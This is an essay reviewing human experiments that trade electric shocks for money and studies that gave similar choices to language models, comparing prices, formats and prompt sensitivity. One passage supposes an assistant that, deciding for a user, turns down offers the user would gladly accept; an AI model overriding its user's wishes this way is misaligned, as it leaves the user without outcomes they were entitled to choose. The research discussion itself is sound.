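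Guilt does not always stop people from taking the money, though. The 61 participants in the 2025 paper by Contreras-Huerta and colleagues first made choices about shocking a stranger for money, and at least a week later rated how blameworthy such choices were. To some degree, 97 percent condemned choices they were liable to make. An earlier analysis of the same data found that those who did this most also felt more guilt and conflict while choosing.

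### When does the gap disappear or reverse?

If people dislike profiting from someone's pain, the gap should depend on whether the money looks like a profit. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing gains into losses. In the gain version, a student might choose between gaining ¥15 with ten shocks and gaining ¥10 with five. In the loss version, the student would choose between losing ¥10 with ten shocks and losing ¥15 with five. In both versions, choosing five more shocks leaves the decider ¥5 better off. The students received ¥40 at the start, so they always had money to lose.

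The students spared the stranger more often than themselves when they were earning money, but treated the two about equally when they were avoiding a loss (p = 0.42). That non-significant result alone does not show that the gap disappeared, but the researchers also tested the change between gains and losses directly, and it was large (p < 0.001). Under placebo, the 46 men in the second study also showed a clear gap for gains and almost none for losses.

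Loss aversion alone doesn't seem to explain this difference between gains and losses. People generally dislike losing money more than they like earning it, and overall the students did choose the painful option more often when it would save them from a loss. But loss aversion should lower both prices by the same factor. If losses counted double, someone who charged 30p for their own shock and 50p for a stranger's would charge 15p and 25p, and the stranger's price would still be two thirds higher. The separate estimates for money and shocks also suggest a different explanation. In both versions, the weight students gave to the money depended on who got the shocks, but they gave extra weight to the stranger's shocks only for gains.

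Zhang and colleagues think the difference comes from how people see the situation. Earning money from someone's pain looks like harming them. When people stand to lose money instead, accepting a larger loss to spare the other person looks more like making a sacrifice to help, which people may feel less obliged to do. In the second study, the men rated how much they saw the task as harming or helping the other person. On placebo, they were more inclined to call it harming when they stood to earn money. They gave these ratings after making their choices, so they may partly have been describing what they had just done.

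In the Peking experiments, the researchers told students that a coin toss would make one member of each pair the decider and the other the receiver. In fact both were deciders, and no stranger ever received a shock. One reviewer nonetheless praised the design for not deceiving participants. The false story should not much affect the comparison between gains and losses, because it was the same in both, but the prices depend on whether the students believed it.

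The gap reverses when the decider takes the shocks and the stranger gets the money. Participants in Santa Barbara accepted fewer offers in this condition than in any of the other three. They did take some shocks to earn money for the stranger, but they more often chose to shock the stranger to earn money for themselves.

This reversal could arise simply because participants cared less about a stranger's money than about their own, even if their own pain had not become more important to them. For example, someone who wants 30p to take a shock, and who cares half as much about a stranger's money as about their own, will take the shock only if the stranger gets at least 60p. Volz and colleagues also found that participants who gave up more money to spare the stranger were not detectably more willing to take shocks to earn the stranger money.

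For this reason, one of the reviewers of the Peking paper rejected the word "hyperaltruism". The reviewer argued that most people think they have a duty not to hurt someone for personal gain, which psychologists call instrumental aggression, so declining to do it is not altruism, let alone an extreme form of it. True altruism would be taking shocks so that someone else gains, which people were least willing to do. This objection applies to the name, not the measurements, but it does explain why the same people can seem unusually altruistic in the shock task and ordinary when asked to give to charity.

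When no pain is involved, people often favour themselves. *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* found that participants were more willing to risk a financial loss to others than to themselves. In the 2020 online studies, participants could also earn money by ticking boxes on a screen, and they worked less when the money went to a stranger. Those with a larger gap in the shock task showed less of this bias. The 2025 laboratory experiment, which had people squeeze a handle, detected no link between harm aversion for others and willingness to work for them, but with 61 people it could not have ruled out a link as strong as the one found online.

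### The gap is a difference between two prices

The gap can be larger because a person charges more for the stranger's shocks or because they charge less for their own. In the second Peking study, men took a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in social bonding, in one session and a placebo in the other. The gap for losses came back with oxytocin. The hormone may have made the men kinder to the stranger, but they could also have charged less for their own shocks.

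A reviewer noticed that, compared with placebo, oxytocin did not make the men more likely to choose the less painful option for the stranger, and made them less likely to choose it for themselves. In their reply, Zhang and colleagues reported that the less painful option had become less popular in both cases, but that the drop was much larger for the men's own shocks. Oxytocin therefore widened the gap between the men's choices for the stranger and for themselves, even though they chose more pain for the stranger overall.

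Suppose a man charges 40p per shock, whether it goes to him or to a stranger, so there is no gap between his prices. If he later charges 25p for his own shocks and 35p for the stranger's, he has become "hyperaltruistic" by 10p, even though he will now hurt the stranger for 5p less than before.

Levodopa seems to have made people more willing to shock the stranger. It left no detectable gap between the two prices, and people who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the whole task than people on placebo. Citalopram, an antidepressant, raised both prices. The gap grew from 9p to 13p, but the ratio of the stranger's price to one's own stayed close to 1.2, and the difference in kappa did not change detectably. Whether citalopram "increased the asymmetry" therefore depends on how one measures it. Readers most need the two prices, so an experiment should not report only the gap.

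### What would a model have to match?

In the British experiments, people without an active drug charged roughly 20p to 50p for a mild shock. The ratio of the stranger's price to one's own is a better target than the pence, because it does not depend on the currency or on how painful the shock is. It ranges from about 1.2 to 2. People also change their behaviour in particular ways when the arrangement changes:

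| Arrangement | What people do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser earns the money, and the shocks go to the chooser or a stranger | Charge more for the stranger's shocks, both to add and to remove them | Several samples in three laboratories; 2014 for adding and removing separately |
| The same choice, but everyone knows it is imaginary | Spare the stranger 5 to 9 percentage points more often | Two online samples |
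| More shocks save the chooser from losing money | Treat themselves and the stranger about equally | Two samples, one laboratory |
| The stranger gets the shocks and the money | Accept about as often as when they keep the money themselves | One sample, borderline result |
| The chooser gets the shocks and the stranger gets the money | Accept the fewest offers | One sample |

The first row is the easiest to match for the wrong reason. A model that refused every offer to hurt a stranger would get the direction right, but its price for the stranger would be a floor effect and the ratio would have no upper limit. A model that followed a simple rule that other people's pain counts for more would do better, and might even produce a ratio of 1.5. But it would fail to match the third row, because it would apply the rule just as much when the money was a loss avoided. The fifth row tests whether the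 model discounts a stranger's income as people do.

People vary widely around these averages. If about a third of them charge the same to hurt a stranger as to hurt themselves, or charge more to hurt themselves, then a single model that charges the same for both is well within the human range. A gap that stayed the same in every row, or that changed with the wording of the prompt but not with who was paid, would be a stronger sign of a mismatch.

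## What happened when a pain-for-money experiment was put to language models?

In *TPvG*, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested oxytocin) gave eleven language models a written version of *Pain-versus-Gain*, a human experiment from 2012. In it, one person can spend money to weaken another person's shocks. The decider never gets the shocks, so the experiment can measure the price put on harm to others but can't test the self-other asymmetry.

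### The human experiment

*What we say and what we do*, a Cambridge study, tested 20 people in the version with real consequences. Each decider first met the receiver and felt a weak sample shock, then got a £20 note and completed 20 trials in another room. On each trial they could spend up to £1. Spending nothing gave the receiver the strongest shock, spending the full £1 cancelled the shock, and anything in between bought a weaker one. After each choice the decider watched a video of the receiver's hand. The receiver was a confederate, and the videos were recordings of real shocks. The team excluded four people who doubted the set-up. At the end, a button multiplied the remaining money by a random factor of up to 10, so a decider who kept everything could leave with as much as £200.

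The outcome is the *money kept* out of £20. A lower figure means that the decider gave more weight to the receiver's pain, but it is not a price of harm, because the cost of sparing the receiver never changes. Suppose the shock has ten levels and each 10p removes one of them. A decider whose price is 20p per level should spend the full £1 every time and keep nothing. So should a decider whose price is £20 per level. One whose price is 5p should keep all £20. To end up in the middle, a decider has to mind the strong levels more than the weak ones. If $h(s)$ is what they would pay to spare the receiver a shock of level $s$, they should go on spending until the next level is worth only 10p to them:

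$$h(s)-h(s-1)\approx 10\text{p}$$

Money kept therefore gives at best one point on a person's price curve. Deciders in the real version spent £7.48 on average, or 37p a trial, which is close only by coincidence to the 40p that Crockett's deciders paid to spare a stranger one shock. The 37p bought a weaker shock rather than one fewer shock, and it cost the decider about £2 in expected winnings if all the factors from 1 to 10 were equally likely.

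The Cambridge team wanted to know whether people do what they say they would do. They first asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74 percent expected deciders to keep less money when the shocks were real than when they were imaginary. The team then compared the real version with four imaginary ones, each with a different group of people:

| Version | What participants went through | People | Money kept |
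|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Read a short description, then said whether they would give up the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it | 26 | £1.53 |
| Enriched Scenario | Read a longer description with more detail | 63 | More than in Scenario |
| Trial-by-Trial | Made 20 choices on a computer about imaginary money and shocks | 18 | More than in Enriched Scenario |
| Near-Real | Did the same after meeting the receiver and feeling the sample shock | 15 | More than in Trial-by-Trial |
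| Real | Did the same with a real £20 and videos of the shocks | 20 | £12.52 |

People kept about eight times as much money in the Real version as in the Scenario, the opposite of the survey's prediction. Every decider in the Real version kept some of the money, while only 7 percent of the Scenario group said they would keep any. The Scenario average and spread exactly match a case in which 24 people gave up everything and two kept the whole £20.

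The Scenario and Real versions differ in format as well as in whether the stakes are real, so comparing them can't show that real money makes people selfish. The Scenario offers one choice between two extremes. The Real version offers twenty small choices, so a person can keep 60p and spend 40p each time and feel that they have been fairly decent. The team detected no difference between the Near-Real and Real versions, which share a format (p = 0.91), although groups this small could have hidden a difference of around £3 in either direction.

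A scanner experiment by FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2012), in *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, better isolates the effect of real consequences. The same 14 people did 20 real and 20 imagined trials. They kept £15.77 when the consequences were real and £14.45 when they were imagined (p = 0.025). The £1.32 difference is about an eighth of the £11 gap between the Scenario and Real versions. Having the same people do both may have shrunk the difference, since anyone who remembered their imagined choices might want to stick to them. Still, most of the gap between what people said they would do and what they did seems to come from the format and the amount of detail.

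Experiments without money give mixed evidence on how far hypothetical answers can be trusted. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* reports that Dries Bostyn of Ghent University and colleagues found people attended more to outcomes and less to absolute principles when a dilemma was real. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 people had to either let two others get a painful shock or shock a third person instead, and their answers to traditional written dilemmas did predict what they did. Both findings can be true, because the people who are most reluctant on paper may also be the most reluctant in person, even if everyone's choices shift in the same direction when the dilemma is real.

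Every choice a language model makes in such an experiment is hypothetical, so its choices should be compared with those of people who also imagined the money and the shocks and answered in the same format.

### Turning the laboratory into text

To rewrite the experiment, two psychology experts marked what they could reuse from the 2012 paper, such as the roles, the consent procedure, the layout of the rooms and the £20. They had to invent the rest, following rules they set themselves. They could describe only what a participant could have seen of the room and the equipment. They based the sensation of the sample shock on the weak shock in the original, and any conversation with the receiver had to be neutral and unrelated to the task.

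The language-model experiment had five formats with the same names as the human versions. In the first two, the model reads the situation and answers one question, "What would you choose to do?" In the other three, it makes a series of decisions, each time answering "How much do you choose to spend this trial?"

For the Real format, the team also had to replace the video with text, so they wrote eleven descriptions of how the receiver's hand moves, from no shock up to the strongest. To check them, they shuffled the descriptions 30 times and had GPT-4o, one of the models in the experiment, rank them by intensity. It did so almost perfectly (an average rank correlation of 0.994), so the order is clear, at least to a language model. The ranking doesn't show whether a written hand movement affects a reader as much as the video affected deciders.

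The experiment tested eleven models: four Llama models, three Qwen models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The published averages and spreads for the one-shot formats are consistent with ten runs per model.

### What the models kept

The averages over all eleven models and the results for seven of them were as follows, in pounds out of £20:

| Model | Scenario | Enriched Scenario | Trial-by-Trial | Near-Real | Real |
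|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.36 | 0.55 | 7.28 | 7.31 | 4.86 |
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 0 | 13.23 | 14.03 | 12.40 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Centaur-70B | 0 | 0 | 4.75 | 2.97 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 8.14 | 10.00 | 3.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both one-shot formats, ten of the eleven models gave up the whole £20 in every run. The averages of 36p and 55p come entirely from Llama3.1-8B. Its figures are consistent with keeping all the money in two of ten Scenario runs and three of ten Enriched Scenario runs, which would be five of the 220 answers from all the models.

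Nine of the eleven models kept more money in the Trial-by-Trial format, where they had to name a sum for each trial, than in the Scenario. Llama3-8B went from giving up everything to keeping about two thirds of the money, which left the receiver with a fairly strong shock on a typical trial.

The models kept £7.28 on average, but only DeepSeek-V3, at £7.65, was within 50p of that. In both families with models of different sizes, the larger ones kept less. The two small Llamas each kept £13.23 and the original 70B Llama kept £3.20, while Qwen2.5-14B kept £10 and Qwen2.5-72B kept nothing. Two families are too few to show that larger models generally keep less, especially since developers change much more than size from one model to the next.

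Some of the mid-range figures probably don't come from weighing pain against money. Qwen2.5-14B kept exactly £10 in every run of the Trial-by-Trial and Near-Real formats, and GPT-4o did so in every Near-Real run. The simplest way to keep £10 is to spend 50p on each of the 20 trials. Someone might choose 50p because the next level of pain is worth just 10p to them, but someone who ignored the shocks and picked the middle of the scale would get the same result.

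Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max spent the full £1 on every trial of every sequential format. This is a floor effect, so the results cannot distinguish a model that would keep some of the money if each trial offered £2 from one that would never keep any. The same applies to the ten models that gave up everything in the one-shot formats. The most that such a model would give up could have fallen a long way between the Scenario and the Enriched Scenario without changing the amount it kept.

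Of the eleven models, Centaur would be expected to behave most like people, because it was trained on their choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. In TPvG, however, it kept less money with each step towards the Real format, whereas people had kept more. It also did not differ clearly from Llama3.1-70B. Its average was £1.55 higher in the Trial-by-Trial format, but both models varied so much between runs that ten runs each can easily produce such a difference by chance.

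Centaur's training may explain this. The preprint *Centaur* (2024) lists experiments such as gambling games, memory tests and grammar judgments, but none in which people trade someone's pain for money. Moral decisions appeared only in a later test on unfamiliar material, where Centaur predicted people well. Most of its tests were also easier in one respect, because Centaur was given a real participant's choices so far and could use that person's habits to predict the next one. In TPvG it had no participant's choices to go on. Binz and colleagues consider it a much harder test to run the model on its own earlier answers, and they tried this on only three kinds of task.

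### How human is the pattern?

People and models behaved in broadly similar ways. Both gave up nearly all the money when they answered one question about a written scenario, and both kept much more when they made a series of choices. Judging by the scanner experiment, the format probably affects people's choices more than whether the money is real. The models' results are consistent with that, since their choices also varied with the format even though their money was never real.

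But TPvG changes the question as well as the format. A model asked "What would you choose to do?" can state a principle, and most of what it has read about hurting people for money points to one answer. When the question is "How much do you choose to spend this trial?", the model has to give a number, and the obvious numbers include some well below £1. To find out whether the repetition or the wording made the difference, someone would have to ask the second question just once, about a single trial. The human study has a similar weakness, because its Scenario also asked people to choose between giving up the £20 and keeping it.

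Two other changes affected people but made no detectable difference to the models' average. People kept more money when the written scenario had more detail, and more still when they had met the receiver and felt the sample shock. The sample shock may explain part of this difference between people and models. Deciders in the Real version rated it at only 3.25 on a scale where 10 was extreme pain, so some may have found the shocks milder than they had feared, while a model that reads about a mild shock has no such fear to correct.

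The models differed most from people in the last step, from the Near-Real to the Real format, where the receiver's reactions appear. The average amount the models kept fell from £7.31 to £4.86. People showed no detectable change at that step, and they kept more in the Real version than in the Trial-by-Trial one. (Zhang and colleagues reverse this last result in their introduction but report it correctly in their results section.) Four models, Qwen2.5-14B, GPT-4o, Gemma-2-9B and DeepSeek-V3, account for about nine tenths of the fall, and only their drops were statistically significant. Llama3.1-8B kept about £1 more when it could read the receiver's reactions, such as a jerk of the hand.

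Even those four responded differently. After the reactions appeared, spending by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B varied more from trial to trial, while Gemma's varied less and DeepSeek's hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models respond to harm-related wording in the prompt rather than to whatever makes people hold back.

The result leaves open whether models respond to suffering differently from people. For people, the step from Near-Real to Real added the sight of the receiver's hand reacting, which should make them spend more, and a real £20 to lose, which should make them spend less. These effects could have cancelled out. For a model, the £20 is imaginary in both formats, and the main change is a new description of somebody's pain after each choice. It is quite possible that people who imagined the money and read the same descriptions would also keep less, but no one has tested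 such a group. TPvG calls its comparison descriptive because its human figures come from the 2012 laboratory study.

Another concern is that a model's training data may have described the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) makes the general point that language models' training texts describe famous psychology experiments and their results, so a model can recognise one and produce the expected answer. TPvG makes recognition easier by following the published procedure closely, down to the layout of the rooms. But the results are evidence against simple imitation, because a model imitating the 2012 findings should have kept the most money in the Real format, and only Llama3.1-8B did.

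The models are also old by now. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, among the strongest of the eleven, both date from 2024, and newer models may not behave more like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models predicted people's responses in hundreds of psychology experiments before and after post-training. Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison, and the decline was larger in newer generations of models. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small and averaged over tasks that have little to do with pain. They give some reason to expect newer chat models to differ from people more than the Qwen2.5 models in TPvG did, but no reason to expect them to keep either more money or less.

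Newer models aren't always more generous, either. Across the 24 models in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, the share of altruistic choices ranged from 48 percent for Mistral Nemo to 85 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in 2024. The more recent Gemini 2.5 Pro fell between them. The safest way to learn what a current model would do in Pain-versus-Gain is to rerun the experiment with that model.

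### Has anyone given models the full shock task?

No published study appears to have given a language model the full shock task that Contreras-Huerta and colleagues and others have used with people, in which the person shocked is sometimes the decider and sometimes a stranger. The task is also missing from the large collections of human experiments that researchers use to compare people with models, including the 160 experiments behind Centaur. Psych-201, the much larger set that Binz and colleagues put together in 2026, covers more than 200,000 participants, but its additions on moral judgment are the Moral Machine, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare, and a study of harmful omissions. To test models on the shock task, a researcher would first have to convert the human trials to text.

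Several experiments have used parts of the pain-for-money design. In the experiment by Cedro and colleagues the harm always fell on the user, and in the one by Keeling and colleagues it always fell on the model. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), models chose between buttons that would harm the user, another model or themselves, so the victim varied as it does in the shock task, but no money was involved. The researchers also pushed the models' internal activity towards a pattern associated with pain, and they do not interpret the resulting choices as a preference for harm.

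| Experiment | Who gets hurt | Who gains | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human shock task | The decider or a stranger | The decider | Money |
| TPvG | Another participant | The model, as decider | Money |
| Cedro and colleagues | The user | The user | Money |
| Keeling and colleagues | The model, by stipulation | The model | Points |
| *The Pain Axis* | The user, another model or the model itself | Nobody, or the model or user gets relief from pain | No money |

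Calculating an asymmetry from the model's own pain in one row and a stranger's pain in another can be misleading. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), Gemma-2-9B played Keeling's game and chose the option that carried pain for itself in only 2 of 897 valid answers. In the Trial-by-Trial format of TPvG, it kept £9.04 of its £20 and let another participant take the shocks. Together, these results would suggest that the model protects itself but lets strangers be hurt for money, the reverse of what most people do in the shock task.

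But the game offered one choice at a time and paid in points, while the £9.04 came from a series of choices about money. When TPvG asked Gemma a single question, it gave up the whole £20 to spare the stranger in every run. So when the formats were more similar, Gemma almost always avoided both kinds of pain. Because both results are floor effects, they can't show which kind of pain Gemma would give up more to avoid.

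## What price do language models put on a user's pain?

Cedro and colleagues avoided floor effects with five of their six models, so they could estimate prices for those five. For a shock at half the maximum strength the user would tolerate, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started to accept between €1 and €5. GPT-4o started to accept at about €149, and Mixtral 8x22B refused even €1,000. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

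Pain was one of four discomforts in the experiment. The others were a longer wait for an appointment, a walk to the appointment's new location, and a longer wait for a food delivery when the user had nothing to eat at home.

| Model | Shock at 50% of tolerance | 60-minute wait for an appointment | 60-minute wait for food | 5 km walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €1.07 | €0.96 | €4.19 | €1.64 |
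| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.33 | €1.82 | €5.93 | €4.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €1.86 | €0.20 | €2.15 | €2.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €4.77 | €11.09 | €52.47 | €8.57 |
| GPT-4o | €148.74 | €5.32 | €23.18 | €22.25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | over €1,000 | €7.95 | under €0.10 | €2.84 |

The models differ on which discomforts are worse and on how much money makes up for them. GPT-4o's price for the shock was 28 times its price for the wait at an appointment. Claude's price for the shock was less than half its price for that wait, and its price for an hour of hunger was eleven times its price for the shock. Claude's order may be reasonable, since the prompt doesn't give the length of the shock and plenty of people would probably take a second of pain over an hour without food.

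The paper gives an average pain price of €193, but this counts Mixtral's price as exactly €1,000, when we know only that it is higher. The median of about €3.30 is more informative because it stays the same whatever Mixtral's price is.

### From 500 answers to one price

Each price is based on 500 answers, five for each of 100 sums between €0.10 and €1,000. The team spaced the sums on a logarithmic scale, so each was about 10 percent higher than the last. If they had spaced them evenly in euros, the second sum would have been just over €10, and the experiment would have tested nothing in the range between the first two sums, where four models' prices fall.

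Here is how a set of answers could produce Llama's price of €1.07 (the answers are invented). The model refuses all five times at every sum up to 85 cents. It accepts once at 93 cents, twice at €1.02, three times at €1.12 and four times at €1.23, and from €1.35 upwards it always accepts. With $m$ for the sum in euros, we can write the S-shaped curve as

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\ln m)}}$$

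The best-fitting values of $a$ and $b$ are about −0.98 and 14.1. The chance of accepting is one half when $a+b\ln m=0$, so the price is

$$m=e^{-a/b}=e^{0.98/14.1}\approx 1.07$$

The number $b$ does the same job as choice consistency in the human model.

To see how precise each price was, the researchers drew 2,000 random samples from the answers, with replacement, and refitted the curve to each. The standard deviation of the resulting prices was about 10 cents for Llama and €30 for GPT-4o. These figures reflect only the random variation in answers to one prompt. They don't show how the prices would change with another wording, or whether an S-shaped curve describes the answers well.

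Gemini's price of €1.86 is doubtful because its answers about pain were noisy. A computer can fit a smooth curve to scattered answers and produce a price, but that price is a poor predictor of how the model will respond to an offer of €1 or €5.

### Answers that do not look like prices

In most scenarios, the models switched fairly sharply from refusing to accepting as the money went up. Some of the clearest exceptions involved pain. Gemini's answers were noisy, and Mixtral refused €1,000 for a shock at just 10 percent of the user's tolerance. Llama and DeepSeek, by contrast, accepted any shock below roughly 67 percent of the maximum for about €1. Their prices at 50 percent were already €1.07 and €1.33, so raising the pain from half to two thirds of the user's tolerance seems to have added almost nothing to the price.

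Most of the models also refused or undervalued, in at least one scenario, an offer that carried no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. Cedro and colleagues point out that people are wary of free money too, so this may be a human-like response. But it makes the price of pain harder to interpret, because the same suspicion may account for part of a model's reluctance when the scenario does include a shock. Mixtral's refusals could come from a strong aversion to the user's pain, from distrust of the offer, or from a habit of declining anything that mentions electric shocks. Comparing its answers at 0 percent and 10 percent would help separate these explanations only if it sometimes accepted the painless offer.

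Some models tended to refuse round sums but accept sums close to them. DeepSeek did this at exactly €10, €100 and €1,000 for waiting, and Llama did something similar for hunger. I suspect the prompt caused this, because its template spells out euros and cents separately, so €100 would become "100 euros and 0 cents", which is odd wording for an offer. A fitted curve smooths out these refusals, but a user whose offer was €100 would still lose the money.

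### How much the wording matters

The team then changed the prompt in ten ways to see whether the prices would hold. They ran these tests on the 60-minute wait for an appointment, not on pain, so they show how fragile the method can be without showing how fragile the pain prices are. The table gives the original prompt and five of the changes:

| Version of the waiting prompt | Gemini | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-4o | Mixtral | Claude |
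|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €0.20 | €0.96 | €1.82 | €5.32 | €7.95 | €11.09 |
| Reason first, then answer | under €0.10 | €0.92 | €1.51 | €3.23 | €0.55 | €10.50 |
| First person | €1.19 | €0.92 | €4.41 | €2.49 | €2.93 | €6.74 |
| French | €0.37 | €6.14 | €3.95 | €7.40 | €90.32 | €16.34 |
| Dutch | €0.52 | €1.72 | €2.59 | €10.88 | over €1,000 | €29.99 |
| Chinese | €0.70 | over €1,000 | €4.26 | €4.76 | over €1,000 | €5.94 |

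Translating the prompt had the largest effect. It raised the price in 16 of the 18 cases, and the cost of living in the countries concerned doesn't seem to explain the increase. In English, Llama's price stayed between 92 and 96 cents when the team mentioned the user's gender, changed the type of appointment or asked for reasoning, but in Chinese it refused every sum up to €1,000. Testing it only in English would have made it look very stable.

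The first-person version raised the price for Gemini and DeepSeek and lowered it for the other four. Part of the effect may come from the change in the assistant's role, because the user asks it for help with a decision in the first-person version, whereas it decides alone in the original.

Smaller details in the prompt also changed the price. Claude's price for the wait fell from €11.09 to €8.87 when the prompt described the user as female, and to €8.57 when it described the user as male, so most of the drop came from mentioning gender at all. Mixtral's price was €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor and €2.10 when it was with a lawyer.

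Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the price in all six models. It also removed much of the apparent suspicion of free money and many of the refusals at round sums, though the threshold between refusing and accepting became noisier. Some of the odd behaviour therefore seems to come from forcing the model to answer in one word. The pain prices also all come from one-word answers, and nobody has checked whether Mixtral would still refuse every offer, or GPT-4o still require €149, with step-by-step reasoning.

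While debugging their code, the researchers also found an offer that Gemini accepted or refused depending on a single space in the prompt, even at temperature zero. The offer may have been close to Gemini's indifference point, where such flips are expected. At temperature zero, a model always gives the answer with the higher score, so when "Yes" and "No" are almost tied, a tiny change in the scores can flip the answer. It would be much more worrying if a space could turn a clear "Yes" into a "No", and one accidental example doesn't show how often that happens.

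If changing the prompt affects pain prices about as much as waiting prices, it could easily reorder the four models whose pain prices were between €1 and €5. GPT-4o would probably stay well above them, because its price for waiting never changed by much more than a factor of two in the ten tests, and its price for pain was 31 times Claude's.

### Why these euros cannot be set beside pence per shock

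At 85p to the euro, Llama's €1.07 comes to 91p. The deciders Crockett and colleagues tested in 2014 wanted 30p to take an extra shock themselves and 50p to give one to a stranger. Llama's figure and the human figures have different units, so they don't show that Llama's price is two or three times as high as people's.

The human price is for one more mild shock, while Llama's is for a single shock at half the user's tolerance. If the two shocks are equally bad, Llama's price is 91p per mild shock, three times what people wanted for a shock to themselves. If the half-tolerance shock is as bad as five mild ones, Llama's price is 18p per mild shock, well below what people wanted. So we can't tell whether Llama's price is above or below the human one. The comparison is clear only for GPT-4o and Mixtral. GPT-4o's €149 would match the human prices only if one half-tolerance shock were as bad as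 250 to 420 mild ones.

The human studies also used shocks of different strengths. The 2014 and 2015 experiments used a mildly painful shock. In *Mindfulness training reduces slippery slope effects in moral decision-making and moral judgment*, the experimenters set the shock at level 8 for each participant, on a scale where 10 was unbearable. A price of 50p would mean something quite different at these two intensities, even though the choices look the same on the screen.

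The models' prices per shock may also not be comparable with the human ones. People in the shock task usually chose between some shocks and more shocks, so their price is for adding to pain that would happen anyway. The models chose between one shock and none, so if they required extra money to agree to any pain at all, the full extra amount would be included in the price of that one shock and make their prices look high next to the human ones.

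The decider also kept the money in the shock task, whereas in *Cash or Comfort?* the model decided and the user got both the shock and the money. The model's price therefore doesn't correspond to the human price for one's own shocks or for a stranger's, so we cannot use it as either side of a self-other comparison.

### A closer human comparison

Volz and colleagues gave people a decision much closer to the one the models faced. In one of the four conditions of their Santa Barbara experiment, participants accepted or refused offers on behalf of a stranger who would get both the shock and the money. Each offer was for a single shock, whose strength varied from offer to offer. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the answers, as the Antwerp team later did with the models.

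| | Shock task | Santa Barbara, deciding for a stranger | *Cash or Comfort?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Up to 20 shocks of fixed strength | One shock, up to 8 out of 10 in pain | One shock, as a percentage of tolerance |
| Who gets the shock | Decider or stranger | Stranger | User |
| Who gets the money | Decider | Stranger | User |
| Largest sum | About £20 | $2 | €1,000 |
| Consequences | Real | Real | Imaginary |

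The stranger was the next participant, who really got the shocks and the money. Everyone made 100 of these decisions. They saw each offer as two bars, one for the reward and one for the pain. A full reward bar stood for $2, or about €1.75.

People accepted fewer offers for a stranger than for themselves. When they would get both the shock and the money themselves, the reward influenced their choices more than the pain did, but the two counted about equally when a stranger would get both. Volz and colleagues suggest that people put avoiding harm ahead of making money when they decide for somebody else. An assistant that did the same would turn down some offers that its user would have gladly accepted.

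The paper reports how heavily people weighed pain against reward, but doesn't give a price in dollars. We can estimate one roughly by assuming that both bars ran from 0 to 1 in the analysis. Equal weights then mean that people needed about 25 cents more to accept a shock one point worse on the ten-point scale. This is only the price of the added pain. The full price of a shock also depends on how willing people were to accept offers in general, which the researchers estimated as a separate term.

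Still, people accepted offers on a stranger's behalf when the most anyone could get was $2. For a shock at half the user's tolerance, Llama's and DeepSeek's prices were below that maximum, Gemini's was slightly above it, and Claude's was nearly three times as high. Three and perhaps four of the models were therefore in roughly the same range as people, while GPT-4o and Mixtral were far outside it.

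I wouldn't put it more strongly, because the sums on offer may have shaped the human answers. Someone who sees a hundred offers, none above $2, may come to think of $1.50 as generous. If the offers had gone up to €1,000, as they did for the models, the same person might have held out for a lot more. The people also decided for an unknown student with real electrodes on the hand, while the models decided for a user who had supposedly put them in charge. A fair test would give people the models' prompt, with the same range of sums and an imaginary user, but no one seems to have done this.

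### Have newer models changed?

*Cash or Comfort?* appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, but no published study seems to have put its pain question to newer models. In the closest follow-up, *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models how much a user should get for a 60-minute delay, naming a different country each time, 193 in all. They read the prices from a fitted curve, as in *Cash or Comfort?*.

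The models still disagreed. For users in Europe, the average price ranged from $6.30 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to $20.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For users in Africa, it ranged from $1.10 for GLM-5.2 to $16.50 for Mistral Large 3. The new offers only ran from $1 to $25, and the researchers recorded any price outside that range as $1 or $25, so the highest price could be at most 25 times the lowest. The smaller spread than in 2025, when the highest price for an hour's wait was 55 times the lowest, may therefore not mean that the models disagree less.

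The prompt's wording still affected some models' prices. When He and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 gave fairly similar prices each time. Mistral Large 3 gave continental averages between $9 and $18 with two of the versions. With the third, a paraphrase, it gave exactly $25 for all 193 countries, which is another floor effect.

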